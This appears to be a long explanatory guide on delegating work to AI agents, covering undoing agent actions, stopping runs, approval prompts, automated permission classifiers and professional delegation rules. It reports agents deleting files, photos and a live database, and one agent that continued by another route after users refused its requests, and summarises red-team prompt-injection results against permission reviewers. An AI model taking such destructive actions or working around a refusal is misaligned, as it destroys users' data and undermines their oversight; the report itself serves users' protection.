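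Settings that control sharing only partly help, because people find them hard to get right. Wu and colleagues asked 205 people to decide what an imagined assistant could share in areas such as health, finance and entertainment. Participants often allowed too much or too little. The researchers built a system that predicted each person's choices from their earlier decisions and those of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time, or 94.4% when it predicted only the cases it was confident about. At 85%, about one decision in seven would go against the user's wishes, which is tolerable when sharing a seat preference but not a diagnosis.

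Leaving information out of the context is more dependable, since an agent can't pass on what it never had. Before starting the receipts job, the user could remove the pharmacy receipts if the accountant doesn't need them. Limiting the spreadsheet to five columns also helps keep home addresses and card digits out of the finished file, though the agent still reads them. If the product remembers facts from earlier conversations, the user can delete the irrelevant ones or turn memory off for the session.

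Unless the model runs on the user's own computer, the text it reads also goes to the company that operates it. The user can look up how long that company keeps the text and whether it trains models on it. It is harder to find out what a connected service does with the data it receives. Zhong and colleagues say that leaked passwords and keys "cannot be unread". A user can replace a leaked password, but can't make a leaked medical history private again.

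## Can the agent be stopped, and its work undone?

Most of what an agent does on an ordinary job is easier to undo than a leak of someone's medical history, but often only if the user has prepared. Before handing over a task, the user can go through the actions the agent might take and ask how they would reverse each one and how much time they would have to do so.

### Which actions can be undone

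Edits are the easiest to undo if the file has a version history. Dropbox and Google Docs keep earlier versions automatically, and many programmers use git. These histories have gaps, though. Git tracks only selected files in a project, and Zhong and colleagues note that the files it leaves out are often sensitive or very large.

Whether a user can recover a deleted file depends on how the agent deleted it. A user can restore a file from the bin, but the usual shell commands for deleting files skip the bin. An online service may keep deleted files, commonly for about a month, so the user has to notice the loss within that time to recover them.

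Payments can sometimes be reversed. A shop will usually take back an unwanted kettle, but an airline may refuse to refund a flight, and a bank transfer to the wrong person can be very hard to recover. Sent messages are harder to undo. Some email services let the sender cancel a message for a few seconds, which is too short for someone who isn't watching. After that, the sender can only write a correction, which can't make a disclosed secret private again.

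Reversing an action doesn't always reverse its effects. If an agent enters wrong totals in a spreadsheet and the accountant uses them to file a tax return, restoring the old spreadsheet won't correct the return.

### Four losses and what survived

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. By the time he came back, the agent had deleted a year of constitutional law notes and the current syllabus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (November 2026). According to a fuller Chinese report, Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026), the agent had left a message admitting the deletion and asking whether Baude would restore the files through Dropbox or wanted it to try. Baude had not yet noticed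 the deletion, and most agents in the file reports did not admit theirs so early. He recovered everything through Dropbox.

Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork to tidy his wife's desktop, and a single shell command erased about 15,000 family photos taken over fifteen years. A little-known iCloud feature saved them "with days to spare", according to *Fifteen Years in a Single Command*, from the podcast About Claude AI. If the couple had noticed the loss a few weeks later, the photos would probably have been gone for good.

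The recovery of DataTalks.Club's production database depended on a copy that the owner didn't know existed. Alexey Grigorev gives a timeline in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, published in the newsletter alexeyondata. On 26 February 2026, Grigorev was using Claude Code and Terraform to move a different website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Terraform builds and removes servers, databases and networks to match a written description, and records what it has built in a "state file". Claude advised keeping the new site separate from the DataTalks.Club course platform, but Grigorev combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

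The state file was still on Grigorev's old computer. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing platform and started building everything again. Grigorev saw an oddly long list of new items and cancelled the run, but Terraform had already created some duplicates. Grigorev told the agent to delete only those, and fetched the state file so that the agent could compare the duplicates with the originals.

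The agent then replaced the current state file with the old one, and Grigorev didn't notice. Terraform's record now listed the real course platform. When the agent had trouble removing the duplicates one at a time, it proposed "terraform destroy", a command that removes everything in the record. This seemed logical to Grigorev, who let it run. The command deleted the live database, which held two and a half years of students' homework and projects, and all the automatic backups Grigorev could see.

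Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. The missing file explains the duplicates, but it didn't cause the deletion by itself. Terraform could destroy the real platform only after the file was restored, and by then Grigorev had twice passed up a chance to keep the two sites separate or read what the command would remove.

AWS support found a backup on its own side and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Grigorev had paid for a higher level of support to get a quick answer, which added about 10% to the bill.

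The fourth case is the worst and the least certain. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* (September 2026) reports a developer's claim that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The developer has since deleted the Reddit post that made the claim, and *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) notes that nobody has independently verified the claim.

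The agent was repairing software that analysed old stock-options data and had to rebuild a test environment containing Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to files stored somewhere else. The agent treated them as ordinary folders and deleted the live files they pointed to, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. The deletion also damaged the project's git history beyond recovery. Cross reports that the developer had told the agent to modify only the copy, not the original. If so, the agent may have been trying to obey, since the files appeared to be inside the copy.

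| Incident | Task | What the agent could reach | What it deleted | What the owner recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baude | Update page numbers | Course files kept in Dropbox | A year of notes and the current syllabus | Everything, through Dropbox |
| Davidov | Tidy a desktop | The family's photos | About 15,000 photos | The photos, through iCloud, shortly before the time limit |
| DataTalks.Club | Move another website, then remove duplicates | The live platform and its backups | The platform, its database and the visible backups | The database, from a copy held by AWS, after 24 hours |
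| 48,000 files (unverified) | Rebuild a test environment | Live files, through junctions | 48,218 files and the git history | No recovery of the git history |

These four made the news partly because the losses were dramatic, so they aren't evidence of how often recovery works. In the broader collection of file reports, four in ten cases with a known outcome ended in some permanent loss.

### A backup the agent can't delete

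Grigorev had automatic daily backups, and the developer in the Windows case had a git history, but in both cases the agent could delete them. AWS deleted Grigorev's visible backups along with the database because the request specified this. PocketOS likewise lost the backups stored on its deleted volume. Git keeps its history in an ordinary folder inside the project, which an agent can delete or overwrite.

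A user can check whether the agent's planned access would let it delete each backup as well as the original files. The agent can't delete a copy on an unplugged external drive. A folder that syncs with an online service is a weaker backup, because deletions can sync too. The user would then rely on the old versions and deleted files that the service keeps, and an agent with a browser logged in to the same account might be able to erase those.

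Cross writes that Dropbox's history was well outside anything Claude could touch. That may be true, but the agent offered to attempt the recovery itself, which suggests it might have had access. Nobody has published what permissions it had.

It is also safer for users to make the backup themselves before the agent starts. An agent doing a routine backup deleted a developer's entire profile directory after mistaking it for a temporary copy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*.

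Even a backup that the agent can't reach may be incomplete or unreadable. Grigorev admits to never fully testing whether the old backups could be restored. The replacement system tests its backups every night. AWS makes its usual backup at 2 am, and about an hour later a program builds a fresh database from it, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. Another program then runs a simple query to confirm that the database contains readable data. Grigorev also keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage, so a "destroy" command no longer removes every copy.

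At home, the same test takes a few minutes. The user restores the backup to a new folder, compares the number of files with the original and opens several, including the most recent. The new folder matters because restoring over the originals could replace good files with bad ones. A fresh backup just before the handover also helps, because restoring last week's copy of a whole disk would undo a week of the user's own work along with the agent's mistakes.

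Grigorev also turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, and noted that someone can still switch it off by command. It makes an accident less likely but doesn't replace a separate copy. According to Grigorev's own account, agents no longer run Terraform commands. Grigorev now reads each plan and types the commands. This differs from Chandler's earlier report that none of the precautions involved changing the agent.

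### Working on a copy and reviewing the changes

A backup helps after the damage, while working on a copy keeps the originals out of the job, provided the copy is separate. In the Windows case it apparently wasn't, and looking at the folder wouldn't necessarily have revealed that. Running "dir /AL /S" from a folder in the Windows command prompt lists the junctions and similar links inside it. Someone who doesn't want to use commands could move the originals to an external drive and unplug it before the agent starts, so that the agent can't reach them through a link.

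When the agent finishes, the user can compare the copy with the original and bring back only what they want. For the receipts job, that is one new spreadsheet. Copying the whole folder back would also bring back any receipt the agent had damaged, and could overwrite files the user had edited in the meantime.

Many other jobs have a natural point for reviewing a change before it takes effect, such as when an email is still a draft or a shopping basket is unpaid. Terraform can produce a plan listing everything it would create or delete, but Grigorev had let the agent run and apply the plan without reading it closely himself.

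YoloFS, an experimental filesystem by Zhong and colleagues, makes this kind of review automatic for files. It holds back the agent's changes but shows the agent the files as if the changes had been made. After each command, it saves a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files that changed. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try something else. At the end, the user sees the overall changes and accepts or discards them, and the agent cannot accept its own changes.

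To test this, the researchers wrote 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. For example, a program meant to check code for errors deleted source files. Some of the harmful instructions were in a short script that the agent could have read first, while others were in compiled programs without source code. Claude Code on its own failed to prevent the damage in 10 of the 11 tasks and asked the user before proceeding in the other. With YoloFS, the same agent noticed the damage and undid it in 8. In one of these, without being told to look for damage, it saw that the checking program had deleted two files, reasoned that this was unusual for such a tool, and went back to the previous snapshot.

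In the other three tasks, the agent accepted the harmful changes because they looked like part of the job. One script copied a project's source code to a new place and then deleted the original, and the agent saw the deletion but took it for normal behaviour. YoloFS still held the changes, so a user could have rejected them, but the researchers didn't test whether real users would. This is a serious gap, because the changes the agent accepted are also the most likely to look reasonable to a person skimming a list.

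The projects were also tiny, at 10 to 41 lines of code, and the lists of changes were short. An agent reorganising 20,000 files would produce a much longer list, where a bad deletion would be easier to miss.

On the 112 routine tasks, YoloFS interrupted the user 0.4 times per task on average, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone. Codex also averaged 0.4 without YoloFS, because it ran commands in a sandbox and asked only when one needed to leave it. A program answered every request in these tests and chose "don't ask again" whenever it could, so someone who approved each request separately would see more.

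### Stopping a run

Some runs go wrong too fast for a person to intervene. If the developer's figures are right, Claude Code deleted about 470 files a second, so a user who stopped it after ten seconds would have lost about 4,700. A stop control can limit the damage when an agent goes wrong more slowly, such as by working through an inbox or repeating a failed step for hours, but it can't replace a backup.

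Typing "stop" is the least reliable way to stop an agent, as Summer Yue found with her inbox. A stop button works better if it makes the harness end the run without relying on the model to comply. If that fails, the user can force-quit the program or turn off the computer.

These methods may not stop an agent that runs on a company's servers, which can keep working after the user closes the laptop. The user can instead cancel the run on the company's website or cut off the agent's access to the account it is using. Many email services let people use a phone to remove a connected app, which could help someone who is away from the computer running the agent. Finding the right page takes time, so it's better to find it before the agent starts.

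The user can first try the stop control on a harmless job, such as renaming a hundred copied files one by one. They should do this from wherever they expect to be during the real run, then check that the renaming has stopped, because a command the agent started in the background may keep running after the agent has quit.

A time limit helps when nobody is watching the agent, and a small trial gives a rough idea of where to set it. If an agent takes four minutes to enter 20 receipts, 214 should take about 43 minutes, so a limit of 90 minutes leaves plenty of room. If possible, the harness or another program should enforce the limit. In the YoloFS tests, the program that launched each agent gave it three minutes and recorded the run as incomplete if it hadn't finished. If the product has no time-limit setting, an alarm on the user's phone is a reasonable substitute.

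A limit on attempts can catch a loop sooner. For example, the brief can tell the agent to skip and report any file it has failed to open three times. The agent may not follow that instruction, so the time limit is still useful. The agent should also save its work as it goes, or stopping it at the time limit could lose an hour of good entries.

Spending needs two caps, one on the fees for running the agent and one on what it can buy. For the fees, the user should find out whether a "budget" stops the agent or just sends an email when the bill passes a certain amount. If the email arrives at 3 am, the agent could keep adding to the bill until the user reads it in the morning. Several agents running at once may each have their own allowance, so five agents with a £10 cap each could cost £50.

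For purchases, a prepaid card or a card with a low limit works well, because the card company enforces the limit and the agent can't raise it. The agent can still buy the wrong item within the limit, such as the wrong £55 jacket on a card with a £60 limit. The limit also doesn't prevent subscriptions from renewing later, so the user has to cancel them or close the card.

Stopping an agent partway can leave a job half done, with some files in their new folders and others in the old ones. Asking the agent to clean up can cause further damage. Grigorev cancelled the first Terraform run in time to protect the live platform, but the agent deleted the platform when asked to clean up what that run had left behind. With a separate copy of the starting state, a user can discard the half-finished work and start again.

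## Can approving each step replace checks made in advance?

An approval prompt appears before an action runs, whereas a user who stops an agent has usually already seen something go wrong. If people read these prompts carefully, they could skip much of the preparation described so far and refuse whatever looked wrong.

There is a good case for approving each step, because at handover the user has to guess which files the agent will need and whom it will write to. During the run, the harness can show the user the specific file and address to judge. Michael and Roesner point out that the right permission depends on the person and the situation, so a rule that suits one job may be wrong for the next.

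Approval prompts can also help users catch a mistake before the agent builds on it. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), agents carried on after an early error, and people reviewing the run overlooked that error because they expected the agent to correct itself later. Salerno and colleagues cite a 48-person test in which users preferred confirming steps along the way to confirming only at the end.

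But a prompt shows what the agent is about to run, which doesn't always reveal what will happen. In the Downloads example, reading the command wouldn't have revealed that two scans shared a name. Grigorev let an agent run a command that seemed logical but deleted a live database. The agent's description can also be wrong. The most frequent error in *When Should Users Check?* was a mismatch between the action the agent listed and what it did.

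### What people do with the prompts

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. It had reported 93% in an earlier article. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because someone who reads every request closely should still approve 97 of every 100 if 97 are harmless. Anthropic thinks most of the prompts concern safe, routine commands.

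To find out whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

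The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published totals also show how much the commands refused by the testers overlapped with those blocked by auto mode.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

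Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode stopped alone.

Approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes with answering many prompts, explains part of the testers' poor result. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, though people who got through 50 prompts may also have been faster clickers to begin with. Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because the testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session.

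The 13.6% rate may not apply to people guarding their own files, because the testers had nothing of their own to lose and may have assumed that nobody would let them do real damage in a test environment. Anthropic was also justifying a new default for its own product. It gives no examples of the dangerous commands, and no count of the harmless ones that auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions. That count matters because a reviewer that blocks everything would score 100% on this test. Still, even if real stakes doubled or tripled the human score, the automated reviewer, at 89%, would probably beat a typical user.

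People describe themselves as more careful than this. Salerno and colleagues asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests, and 48% said they read them carefully. About a third said they skim them, and a fifth approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher because people were reporting on themselves. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent to save time.

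About 77% of the same practitioners said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do so for anything unexpected. This suggests that a rare prompt about a serious action gets more attention than one of many prompts about routine actions. However, Anthropic's testers mostly approved a serious and unexpected command when they saw one.

Researchers studying Android phones had already found by 2012 that people paid little attention to permission requests and often misunderstood them.

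Refusing a request may not prevent what the user objects to, either. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued by another route. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals. Agents normally look for another way when a user blocks one, which is often useful. But "don't open my passwords file" is a narrower refusal than "don't do anything that needs my password". A user who means the second has to say so, and should probably stop the run if the agent keeps trying.

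### Letting software approve the steps

If people are poor at approving actions, software could do it for them. Anthropic says its auto mode immediately allows actions that only read or search, and edits the agent makes with its built-in tools inside the project folder. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and connected services, goes to a classifier, a separate AI model that decides whether the user authorised the action. A quick first pass flags suspicious actions, and a slower second pass re-examines them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse can't affect the decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode goes back to asking the user for approval.

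In auto mode, Anthropic lets edits inside the project through because programmers can review them with version control. Household folders often have no such history, so an edit could overwrite the only copy of a spreadsheet without a person or a classifier reviewing it. This gap now matters to more people because Anthropic announced in October 2026 that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans.

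The classifier's record on real mistakes is also worse than 89%. In Anthropic's tests, an earlier version wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by the company's employees, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic warned that people who carefully approve every action might be worse off with auto mode.

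In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a piece of work has not agreed to have its history erased. A clear brief is more valuable as a result, because the classifier reads the user's messages. "Don't delete any receipt" should be harder to mistake for consent to deletion than "sort out the receipts", though nobody seems to have measured how much difference clearer wording makes.

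Later evidence is more favourable, and most of it again comes from Anthropic. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples of bad behaviour. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic also graded real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

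For prompt injection, the agent's own model can matter more than the reviewer. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack several agents with planted instructions. Against the newest Claude models, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded with all permission checks off and none succeeded in auto mode, so the reviewer had almost nothing to catch. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was more vulnerable, and automated review in Codex reduced the success rate of attacks on it from 19% to about 6%. OpenAI has since updated that reviewer.

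A user often can't inspect or adjust this kind of review. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents and found that they tended either to ask the user constantly or to leave the decision to an AI model that the user could barely see or control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action that came under a permission, and they found no way to approve actions in advance. Codex had a clearly labelled setting for automated review, which was off by default, but users couldn't turn it on for some tools and off for others. Michael and Roesner studied products from only two companies and had to infer from the outside how the permissions worked.

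Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even though its own study found that people approve most dangerous commands. That advice makes sense only if users get few enough requests to look into each one properly and have some way of checking beyond reading the approval prompt.

### When people write rules and choose "ask"

Yan tested whether people do better when they set the rules themselves beforehand. In August 2026, 113 US residents who didn't work in the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 11 of which were needed for the person's requests, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach: calling the airport to confirm the flight, adding $12 travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old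 timesheet, posting publicly about the trip, reading the person's bank transactions, and reading their private messages.

One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model had already sorted the actions, so eight ran automatically and ten went to the participant for a decision. The third group wrote four rules before the day began, covering spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. They could set each rule to allow the action, ask first or never allow it. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

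| | Approval of every step | Automated review, with doubtful actions sent to the user | Rules written in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who judged every step (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). The difference from automated review was smaller and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Most of the necessary actions went ahead in all three groups.

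The rules failed mostly because they postponed the decision. Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and only 10 to "allow". The overreach then triggered prompts, and people approved two-thirds of it. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, people approved 133, and 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules.

Human approval was the weak point in the other groups too. The AI model in the second group sent all seven overreach actions to the user, who approved 46% of them. Blocking everything the software was unsure about would have prevented all overreach, but it would also have stopped the assistant from booking the ride, binning a promotional email and deleting a duplicate itinerary.

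It is harder to explain why people who had written rules approved more of the same actions than people who hadn't. Some of the strictest participants had chosen "never" and so got no prompt, which would raise the approval rate among the rest but can't account for the whole difference. Only four of the 35 people who wrote rules had set their spending rule to something other than "ask". Even if all four would have refused the lounge pass, 54% of the group would have approved it, compared with 32% of the people who judged every action. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan didn't ask for their reasons.

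The groups weren't fully randomised. Yan assigned people at random at first, then recruited extra participants only for the rules group to bring its size closer to the others. Without the extra recruits, that group had 16 people and the gap between rules and step-by-step approval was 25 points, so they don't seem to have caused the gap.

A bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as a mistake. Yan defined overreach as anything beyond the assigned task, but some people might welcome an offer of travel insurance. Among people who judged every step, 88% let the assistant call the airport, which doesn't seem reckless. Also, no one's real money or messages were at stake.

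Other approvals are harder to explain as a change of taste. The rules group got prompts for 56 overreach actions of a kind they had said the assistant should never take, when asked about similar situations before the day began. They approved 24 of them. They may have had good reasons in the moment, but a person who wants a firm limit can't count on still wanting it when a polite request appears. Participants in all three groups also reported feeling in control, so feeling in control doesn't show how well a permission system protects them.

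Choosing "ask" was understandable for most of the categories. A "never" rule on spending, for example, would have stopped the airport ride as well as the lounge pass. But for private information, "never" would have blocked two kinds of overreach without stopping any necessary action. Yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", probably because they didn't know what the day would bring. Someone who has already listed what a task needs is in a better position to choose.

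The software practitioners were more willing to name absolute limits. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62% said they would never let an agent access sensitive data, 59% said the same of email or other personal information, and 56% would never grant administrator rights. About half said they set limits before the agent starts. These are stated intentions, and Yan's participants also said "never" and then approved. But a practitioner who removes the agent's access to email doesn't have to refuse it later.

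### Rules that are too broad

Other rules allow far more than the user intended. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules letting some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered any script in a language such as Python. Since a Python script can delete files or send data over the internet, such a rule permits nearly everything. Auto mode ignores these broad rules, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

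Clicking "always allow" can authorise more than the action the agent asked about. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks to email a report. A user tired of prompts clicks "always allow", which may also authorise every later email, to any recipient and with any attachment. The paper's system, ConLeash, instead offers permissions limited to certain files and recipients, and prompts the user again if the agent goes beyond them.

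The 16 participants in a user study chose lasting permissions 3.5 times as often when the permissions had these limits as when they covered a whole tool. Fifteen of them preferred ConLeash. In 50 recorded agent sessions, ConLeash detected 278 of the 291 times an agent went beyond what the user had allowed. The user study was small, and a preference for narrow rules doesn't prove that people choose good ones. Still, the results suggest that some people avoid firm rules because the available ones are too broad. With narrower rules, Yan's participants could have allowed the airport ride and ruled out other purchases.

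Some products also use past approvals to prompt users less often. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since people also click "allow" because they are tired or in a hurry. Users may want to review the permissions saved from earlier sessions before handing over a new task, because a hasty approval from months ago may still apply.

### Reviewing the plan instead

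Many agents can present a plan before they start, which gives the user one thing to review instead of dozens. People seem to take plans more seriously than individual permission requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of permission requests. But rejecting a plan doesn't always mean the user caught a mistake. Reading it may have given them a better idea or shown them that their request was unclear. The rejection rate also doesn't show how many of the accepted plans were flawed.

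Controlled experiments with flawed plans are less encouraging. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people supervised an agent on six everyday tasks in a simulation. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. Three of the six plans were faulty. In the groups that couldn't edit the plans, 79% to 97% of people said they trusted each faulty plan to produce a correct result.

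One faulty plan put two currency exchanges into a single step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so one exchange would never happen. Without editing, the agent always failed. When people could edit the plan, the success rate rose only to 10–13%, because most of them left the fault in place or didn't fix it properly. One participant admitted they had "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

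Editing also damaged plans that were already good. The agent had a correct plan for setting some alarms, and succeeded 95% of the time when nobody intervened. When people could edit the plan but not the actions, its success rate fell to 75%. In a travel task, the agent often followed a good plan but still picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Letting people correct its actions raised the success rate from about 5% to just over 20%.

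He and colleagues conclude that involvement during the run helped more consistently than involvement in the plan, although the improvement was statistically significant only in the travel task. This is some evidence for approving each step. But their tasks took only a few actions each, and participants earned a small bonus for every correct result. Those conditions are very different from approving the fiftieth prompt of an afternoon.

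The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now very old, so its failure rates are a poor guide to how current products perform. The results about human participants may be more relevant today. Current models write more polished plans, which could make the remaining faults even harder to notice.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether well-chosen questions make people read a plan more critically. They gave 214 people five AI-assisted writing tasks, each with a plan and a finished draft. Three of the plans contained a planted fault: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. Before giving their final verdict, one group had to say what the AI had assumed in one of the steps. A second group had to pick the most important step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered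 both questions, and a fourth answered neither.

People who considered the assumptions were the least likely to accept faulty work, and people who answered the "what if" question were the most likely. The difference between those two groups was statistically significant, but neither group differed reliably from people who got no question. When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions question was associated with less accurate feedback than no question. These results are too mixed to show that either question helps. Participants rated the "what if" question as more helpful, so their impressions again didn't match their results.

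A user can still benefit from reading a plan if they compare it with a brief written beforehand. If the brief for the receipts job rules out deletion and the plan includes "remove duplicates", the conflict is easy to see. Without the brief, removing duplicates seems reasonable. This comparison won't reveal a step that loses data unnoticed, as in the currency task, and these experiments didn't test it. But it gives the user something more definite to look for than whether the plan seems sensible.

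### Deciding what to settle beforehand

Approving each step can't replace preparation, but Yan's results also show that writing rules isn't enough if they only postpone the decision. For the receipts job, letting the agent work freely in the folder of copies and removing its other access settles most decisions without an approval prompt.

That leaves "ask" for the few actions the user wants to judge at the time. If the agent is going to email the spreadsheet, the user can't sensibly approve that until the spreadsheet exists. When the request comes, the user will learn more by opening the attachment and checking the address than from the prompt alone. It also helps to check whether the brief called for the action, rather than whether the action seems reasonable, because most of the overreach in Yan's experiment could be mistaken for helpfulness.

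A trial run shows whether the user has settled enough in advance. If sorting 20 receipts produces 15 approval prompts, the full set of 214 would produce about 160, far beyond the point at which Anthropic's testers were approving 95% of dangerous commands. The user can find what the 15 prompts had in common and replace them with a narrow rule, such as permission to edit one file. If the only rule that would stop the prompts is permission to run any command, it is safer to move the job into a sandbox first or do that part by hand.

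## What do other professions check before they delegate?

Nurses, trustees and lawyers also have to decide what to settle before delegating work. Their professions have written rules about this, because a patient, beneficiary or client suffers if the delegation goes badly. Most of these rules were written with human assistants in mind, so some apply to AI agents better than others.

### The rules for nurses, trustees and lawyers

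Nursing has had a list called the "five rights of delegation" since the 1990s. *National Guidelines for Nursing Delegation* (2019), a joint statement by the American Nurses Association and the National Council of State Boards of Nursing, explains each one. The right task is one that the assistant's job description or the employer's policies cover. The right circumstance is that the patient's health is stable. The right person has the skills for this particular activity. The right directions are specific to the patient and include what to report back and when. Right supervision means the nurse monitors the work, stays available to step in, and checks the patient's condition afterwards.

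Delegation in these guidelines means giving someone a task outside their usual role, so a nurse can't infer competence from a job title. The employer has to train the assistant in that skill, test them on it, keep the results on file, and retest them periodically. The assistant must confirm that they accept the task, turn it down if they don't feel competent, and consult the nurse before changing how they do it. The nurse tells the assistant what training can't cover, such as "no blood draws in the right arm".

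Trust law took longer to accept delegation. A trustee manages property for someone else. In 1959 the Restatement of Trusts, an influential summary of US law, still forbade trustees to let anyone else choose investments. The Uniform Prudent Investor Act of 1994, a model law that most states have adopted, reversed this. The FDIC's *Fiduciary Law Excerpts or Digest of Applicable Laws, Regulations and Principles* (2025), part of a manual for US bank examiners, reprints the Act with its drafters' comments. Under section 9, a trustee may delegate whatever a prudent trustee of comparable skill could. The trustee must use "reasonable care, skill, and caution" in choosing an investment manager, setting the terms of the job and periodically reviewing the manager's actions.

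The American Bar Association's *Rule 5.3* (2022) is a model for state rules on lawyers who use assistants without a law licence. It requires lawyers to make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that an assistant's conduct fits the lawyers' professional duties. Lawyers are responsible for an assistant's misconduct if they order or knowingly approve it. A supervising lawyer is also responsible if they learn of the misconduct in time to limit its effects but do nothing to correct it. The comments to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 5.3* (2015) add that supervising lawyers should consider that assistants lack legal training and are not subject to professional discipline.

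In 2024 the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 applied lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. According to the summary in the Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026), lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool does and how its output can fail, but they don't have to become AI engineers. They remain fully responsible for the work, and submitting AI output without checking it independently can breach their duties of competence and of honesty to the court.

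| | Nurses | Trustees | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Covered by policy, for a stable patient, with no nursing judgement involved | Anything a prudent trustee of comparable skill could delegate | Support work; guidance on AI keeps legal judgement with the lawyer |
| Delegate's competence | Training and a test in the specific skill, repeated periodically | Care in choosing the manager | For outside help, education, experience and reputation; for AI, its abilities and limits |
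| Instructions | Specific to the patient; the assistant confirms acceptance | Scope and terms that suit the trust's purposes | Appropriate instruction, especially on confidentiality |
| Supervision | Nurse available throughout, then follows up | Periodic review of the manager's actions | Supervision suited to people without legal training; independent checks of AI output |
| Retained responsibility | Overall accountability for the patient | Careful selection, terms and review, but not the manager's decisions | The finished work, and misconduct the lawyer orders, approves or knowingly fails to correct |

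The professions differ most over responsibility. A trustee who has delegated carefully is not liable for the manager's decisions, whereas nurses and lawyers stay answerable for the patient or the work. But under the Act the manager owes the trust a duty of care, so the beneficiary can still bring a claim against the manager. The drafters wrote that a trustee couldn't prudently sign a contract that left the trust without recourse against reckless mismanagement.

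### What bar associations advise about agents

State bars have begun to apply these rules to AI agents, though they differ over what an agent is. Alabama treats AI as a "non-lawyer assistant", which a lawyer supervises much like a paralegal. The Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026) covers systems that deal with prospective clients. NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026) points out that the opinion mainly has the lawyer supervise the company providing the service. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) bases the duty to supervise "technological agents" on the lawyer's duty of competence.

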